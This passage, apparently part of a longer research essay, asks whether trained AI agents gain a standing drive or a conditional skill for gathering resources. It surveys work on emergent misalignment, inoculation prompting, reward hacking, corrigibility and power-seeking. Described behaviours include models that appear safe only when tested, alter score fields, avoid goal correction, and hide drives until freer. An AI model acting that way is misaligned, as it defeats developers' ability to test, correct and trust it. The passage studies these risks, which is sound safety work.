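The ordinary conversations had limited the models' misbehavior mostly to prompts containing something that resembled code. On those prompts, the misbehavior still went well beyond anything in the insecure code.

One example in ten was enough to confine the habit in these mixtures. Agents in the maze experiments needed exceptions in between 1% and 10% of levels, but they were learning by reinforcement. Imitation corrects a confident mistake much more strongly than reinforcement does, and code is very easy to distinguish from conversation, so this result doesn't show that a penalty in a tenth of training would confine gathering as well.

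A second dataset used a subtler cue. It consisted of recipes, and only those for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When poisoned recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. The trigger had spread from fish recipes to the sea in general, and the misbehaviour from poisoning to other kinds of harm. Training can therefore make misbehaviour depend on context, but on a much broader context than the examples required.

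Later training on good behaviour did not reliably remove the habit. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. The models could look well aligned on the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from code. The paper also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model later trained on human feedback was misaligned only in certain contexts. The later training seems to have added an exception instead of erasing the habit, as with the animals' conditioned responses that return in a new chamber.

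These models imitated examples, but reinforcement learning can produce similar gates. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) put language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests. In the others, they learned to overstate their confidence in their answers, copy text that raised an automatic score, or alter a score field directly. Their performance on the intended task often stayed the same or improved, so ordinary monitoring would have missed the change. The shortcuts carried over to other situations in "structured but limited ways", according to the abstract. In several cases, a shortcut was also harder to remove when a model had learned it through reinforcement than when it had copied it from another model.

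These experiments suggest that the rest of the training data matters as much as the rewarded behaviour. A trait spread widely when little else in training opposed it, as with OpenAI's beneficial traits and with insecure code alone, but became tied to a context when the data also contained many easily recognizable examples of the opposite behaviour. This favours the counterargument, but only for cues that a model can easily use. In the experiment with arithmetic hints, where the cue was hard to compute, the model applied the habit to every question.

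### Training a habit under an instruction

Developers can also supply the cue themselves. In inoculation prompting, they train the model on examples with an added instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn "do this when told to" instead of "do this".

This could work because the push towards a demonstrated behaviour is 1 − *q*, as for the image classifiers, so it is small when the model already tends to behave that way. Suppose a model would write insecure code 5% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The instruction cuts the initial push from 0.95 to 0.05, which leaves much less change that could transfer to other contexts.

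*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (October 2025) proposes that when a model is trained with an instruction, the change in its behaviour without that instruction is a constant *k* times the change with it. To test this theory, the researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief. When the instruction was removed after training, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally, but it showed almost none of the extra brevity.

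The theory also predicts that an instruction can be too strong. If it makes the model's answers shorter than the training examples, training has to lengthen them, and the model may end up less brief than it began. The researchers saw a case of this, as well as cases where inoculation had the opposite of the intended effect. Developers would therefore need to check how strongly an instruction affects the original model before training with it.

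*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) applied the method to insecure code. During training, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model very rarely showed emergent misalignment when it had no system prompt or one describing it as helpful, honest and harmless. But telling it "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. "You write insecure code" did so to a lesser degree, and even "You write secure code" had some effect.

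In three datasets, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation removed misalignment under ordinary prompts, but prompts similar in form to the training instruction could still trigger it, including innocent ones and ones with the opposite meaning. The models had apparently learned to respond to the form of the prompt as well as to whether it gave permission. The problem was smaller when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, but neither change eliminated it. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model has both features, so it may be less vulnerable than ordinary fine-tuning.

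The evidence from reinforcement learning itself is thin. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models to cheat on coding tasks. A commenter pointed out that the prompt asking the model to "please hack" produced the highest average misalignment, although inoculation should reduce it. The commenter and the person who replied agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to say much either way.

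An inoculation against gathering might tell the agent during training that it may acquire as much as it likes on this task. The agent could then learn that gathering needs permission. But if it instead learned to gather in response to any instruction about resources, the habit might return even when a user told it to spend as little as possible.

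## Is a conditional skill safer than a standing drive?

An agent that passes the useless-key test won't collect money or computing power during a task that needs neither. But passing the test doesn't limit how much the agent gathers when its goal needs them.

### Goals that always need more

Suppose an agent wants to open as many chests as possible in every room it will ever reach. It will leave a key alone if it knows the key fits nothing. But few keys are useless for this goal, so the agent will behave much like one with a standing drive.

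A narrower goal helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent wants to open one chest worth 10 points, and each key it finds has an independent 90% chance of fitting. The first key adds 9 points on average, the second 0.9, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.009. If the agent loses 3 points for each key it fetches, it stops at one. If it loses 0.05, it stops at three, and if it loses nothing, it never has a reason to stop. The points lost per key therefore limit how many keys it gathers, even though the goal covers only one chest. Losses to other people don't limit the gathering unless the agent's goal takes them into account.

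*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) gives a reason to think that many goals call for gathering. In its theorem, described earlier, agents tend to move towards powerful positions without any standing drive.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that the theorem reveals much about real agents. The theorem shows, by a counting argument, that most ways of reassigning an agent's values among possible states favour keeping options open. But an agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut itself down, however many reassignments would favour staying on. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would probably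 see that these states are much alike, in which case the number of states it can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful, an agent pursuing it, and an agent pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad has many goals that money would serve but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An agent with similar concerns would seek power only within limits. This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from usefulness alone, but it makes safety depend on the agent's other values, just as a person with a mild love of money and strong scruples is safer than one with neither.

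### Do instrumental goals come with limits?

In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that wanting something as a means already limits how an agent pursues it. Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But when buying cocoa powder for the cake, they will take care not to melt the oven or break the eggs, because the cake needs both.

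The limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed doesn't know what the next customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting any ingredient that might be needed. Other chefs share this goal, so the chef also leaves them clean plates and puts the eggs where they can find them. Seizing all the plates would make sense only if baking this one cake were the chef's terminal goal.

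This favours the conditional skill. An agent that values keys as a means will use one up on a chest, or leave some for others, whenever that gets more chests open, while an agent that values keys as an end has no reason to do either.

However, the limits protect only what the agent's own goal requires. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope to extend the protection by having the agent avoid interfering with anyone's access to resources that nearly every goal needs. Such an agent would rarely get in anyone's way, whatever their goals. They even suggest building an agent with only instrumental goals and no terminal ones.

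In the discussion of their essay, one commenter predicted that such an agent would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other terminal goals. The reply was that it would build these things only where doing so didn't interfere with other subgoals, and would leave them available for others to use. The commenter then found the idea more promising as a source of rules of thumb, but still expected fixed constraints to be "either brittle or crippling". Unlike an agent that defers to a person, one that only obeys constraints has nobody to ask when it is unsure whether an action is too drastic. Another reader observed that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

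The cockroach example seems to be the most serious problem for the proposal. People could rely on the agent's restraint only if it counted their projects among the subgoals to protect, and wanting a key as a means doesn't guarantee that. The argument also assumes an agent that plans. An agent that fetches a key by reflex whenever a chest is in view has a conditional skill, but it acts without checking what else it might break. It would be careful only if training had penalized carelessness.

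### How a gate can fail

Training fits a gate to the training contexts, so the gate may be wrong in a new one. In the two-context model, a drive with an exception stayed on 96% of the time when the exception's cue was missing, whereas a triggered skill would have stayed off. But a trigger can be too broad. For example, training on poisoned fish recipes led a model to misbehave on questions about the sea.

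Good behaviour under evaluation may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves in other contexts. Suppose developers run 1,000 tests and the agent never gathers needlessly. If the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the agent, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. But suppose every test contains the cue, while 5% of real situations lack it and the agent gathers needlessly in 96% of those. The true rate is then 4.8%, 16 times that limit. Running 10,000 more tests of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in the wrong estimate. Questioning the agent might not help either, since an honest answer could still be wrong about a tendency that only a different context would activate.

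Thorstad expects such failures to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more environments. A simple agent may learn to collect keys for their own sake, but when Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o about this strategy, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because only opened chests score points.

That answer is weak evidence about what the model would do. Mishra and colleagues found that models could work out the right option in writing and still choose option A out of habit. Thorstad's argument is stronger on breadth of training, which leaves fewer contexts that the agent has never met. But breadth helps the gate only if enough of the added contexts penalize needless gathering and contain a usable cue.

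An agent that uses a skill only when the skill serves its goal can still be unsafe if the goal is wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation*, an ICML 2026 paper, addresses the problem that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goal. For such an agent, keeping its options open would include avoiding correction, so it would use that skill just when developers were trying to fix its goal. The paper proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version, one that allows changes requested through designated channels, without sacrificing performance. This would make a conditional skill safer by changing the goal it serves.

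### When a weak drive matters

Training might also leave a weak drive alongside a well-controlled skill. In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) sees a decent chance that training an AI on many tasks that involve seeking power would lead it to value power for its own sake. One reader of the post interpreted this as a bias toward seeking too much power, which the AI would develop because seeking power had so often worked.

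A slight bias matters little if the agent wants only a few spare keys, but it can matter a great deal if the agent always values having more. Suppose an agent values each extra unit of computing power at 0.01 points for its own sake. Ten units are worth 0.1 points, too little to distract it from a 10-point task, but a million units are worth 10,000 points. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for agents that could value some achievable goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. A weak drive could have this effect in an agent able to acquire enough, even if it looked harmless in tests with small amounts.

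Time can magnify a weak preference in the same way. Marklund and colleagues demonstrate this with an environment of three states:

- **The common state** pays 0 per step. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε on each step.
- **The instrumental goal** pays −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- **The terminal goal** pays a large reward, *M*, and then the agent returns to the common state.

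Let *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01. One trip takes an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. The agent earns 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the agent maximizes a slightly incorrect reward that gives +1 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Going round appears to earn 101 points in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore goes there and never leaves. An error of 2 points, in a task whose goal is worth 100, has reduced its true reward to −1 per step, the worst possible average.

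In general, the agent gets stuck if the incorrect reward satisfies

*r̂*(instrumental) > [*r̂*(common) + ε × *r̂*(terminal)] / (1 + ε)

and also pays more at the instrumental goal than in the common state. With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.99.

Marklund and colleagues measure how far a reward function confuses means with ends by writing it, apart from changes of scale and a constant, as

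(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average. Here the instrumental goal's value is about 97 points above the common state's, and the terminal goal's is about 99 above. The true reward at the instrumental goal is low, but its value is so high that in this example a β above about 2% is enough to make it attractive.

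Their first theorem is that, however small the minimum degree of confusion, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses ε < β/3 and *M* > 9/β², which means an *M* above 900 when β is 10%. The example with *M* = 100 shows that these conditions are stricter than necessary.

This agent has only a weak drive by the test of the useless key, since it would give up no more than 2 points for a step at the instrumental goal. The damage comes from collecting the small bonus repeatedly. If the agent received the bonus only once per trip, it would move on and reach the terminal goal.

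The example concerns an agent that optimizes an incorrect reward, so it applies to a learned drive only if the agent plans with its own learned values. Training with the correct reward in these three states would penalize every step spent at the instrumental goal and push the agent to move on. The danger arises when a situation like this is new to the agent, or when the training reward contains the error.

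Such errors can easily enter a reward that developers learn from human choices. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success. A common method assumes that they like what happened in that clip, so it rewards getting close to success. Marklund and colleagues prove that this method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward if the clips show single steps from the same starting point and enough comparisons link all the states. In that case β is 1. Longer clips reduce the confusion but don't eliminate it.

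### How common are these conditions?

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

1. Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
2. Some states have high value and are easy to revisit, but pay well below the average reward.

They don't estimate how often both hold. Their first theorem covers only the three-state example, and they warn that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. But they expect the problem to arise more widely, and describe a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Getting the key would have led to the end of the level and of the reward. The agent instead stayed on the ladder's top rung, where it could remain indefinitely.

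They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient would stop coming. Another hypothetical agent is supposed to shut itself down. If it earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them.

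The first condition seems common, since many tasks offer their main reward once and then end. The second is stricter, but money, computing power and access permissions often meet it. An agent can hold them indefinitely, and they accomplish little until it uses them. The keys in the running example are less of a problem because they don't carry over to the next room.

The agent must also be patient. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward over unlimited time, but many agents discount later rewards. Suppose the incorrect reward is 5 at the instrumental goal and everything else stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 50 points and moving on about 100, so the agent moves on. With a factor of 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on about 350, so it stays. An agent that knew its deadline would also move on before time ran out. A weak drive is therefore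 most worrying in an agent that runs for a long time and plans far ahead.

### Which outcome is worse?

Capability matters even without a drive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility, the average of how much it values the possible outcomes, will never prefer another position to absolute power.

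But the agent may not be willing to risk much to take control. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. The agent will try only if its chance of success is higher than the utility it expects from not trying. An easily satisfied agent might expect 0.9 without trying, so it would need a chance above 90%. An agent that expects only 0.1 would need a chance above 10%. A weak drive that added 0.02 to the appeal of trying would lower these thresholds to 88% and 8%. In this example, the agent's goals and its chance of success matter far more than such a drive.

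Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best if agents have a good chance of getting near-absolute power. Its usefulness may predict little in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. Effective oversight has a similar effect because it makes attempts to gain power more likely to fail.

Oversight can also make a standing drive safer than a conditional skill. Suppose an agent with a standing drive gathers in every context. An agent with a conditional skill has a goal that calls for unwanted gathering in 5% of contexts, and it gathers by mistake in 2% of the rest, for a total of 6.9%. Without testing, the drive is much worse. But the drive shows up in almost any test, so suppose developers catch and fix it 99% of the time, and catch and fix the skill's failures only 20% of the time. After testing, the expected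 rate of unwanted gathering is 1% for the drive and 5.5% for the skill.

This advantage of the drive disappears if the agent can recognize tests and hide what it wants until it has more freedom. The amount an agent takes each time also matters. An agent that picks up a spare key in every room may do less harm than one that rarely gathers resources but whose goal requires controlling a power grid.

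| Circumstances | Worse outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is limited, gathering has a cost and the gate is reliable | Standing drive | It produces gathering that no task needs |
| The goal is open-ended | Little difference | The goal nearly always calls for more resources |
| Tests reveal drives but miss many contexts of use | Conditional skill | Its failures occur where nobody has tested |
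| Near-absolute power is within reach and the agent is hard to please | Little difference | Power is worth seeking as a means |
| The agent is patient, its goal is limited and its appetite for resources never levels off | Standing drive | Even a weak preference can outweigh the task |
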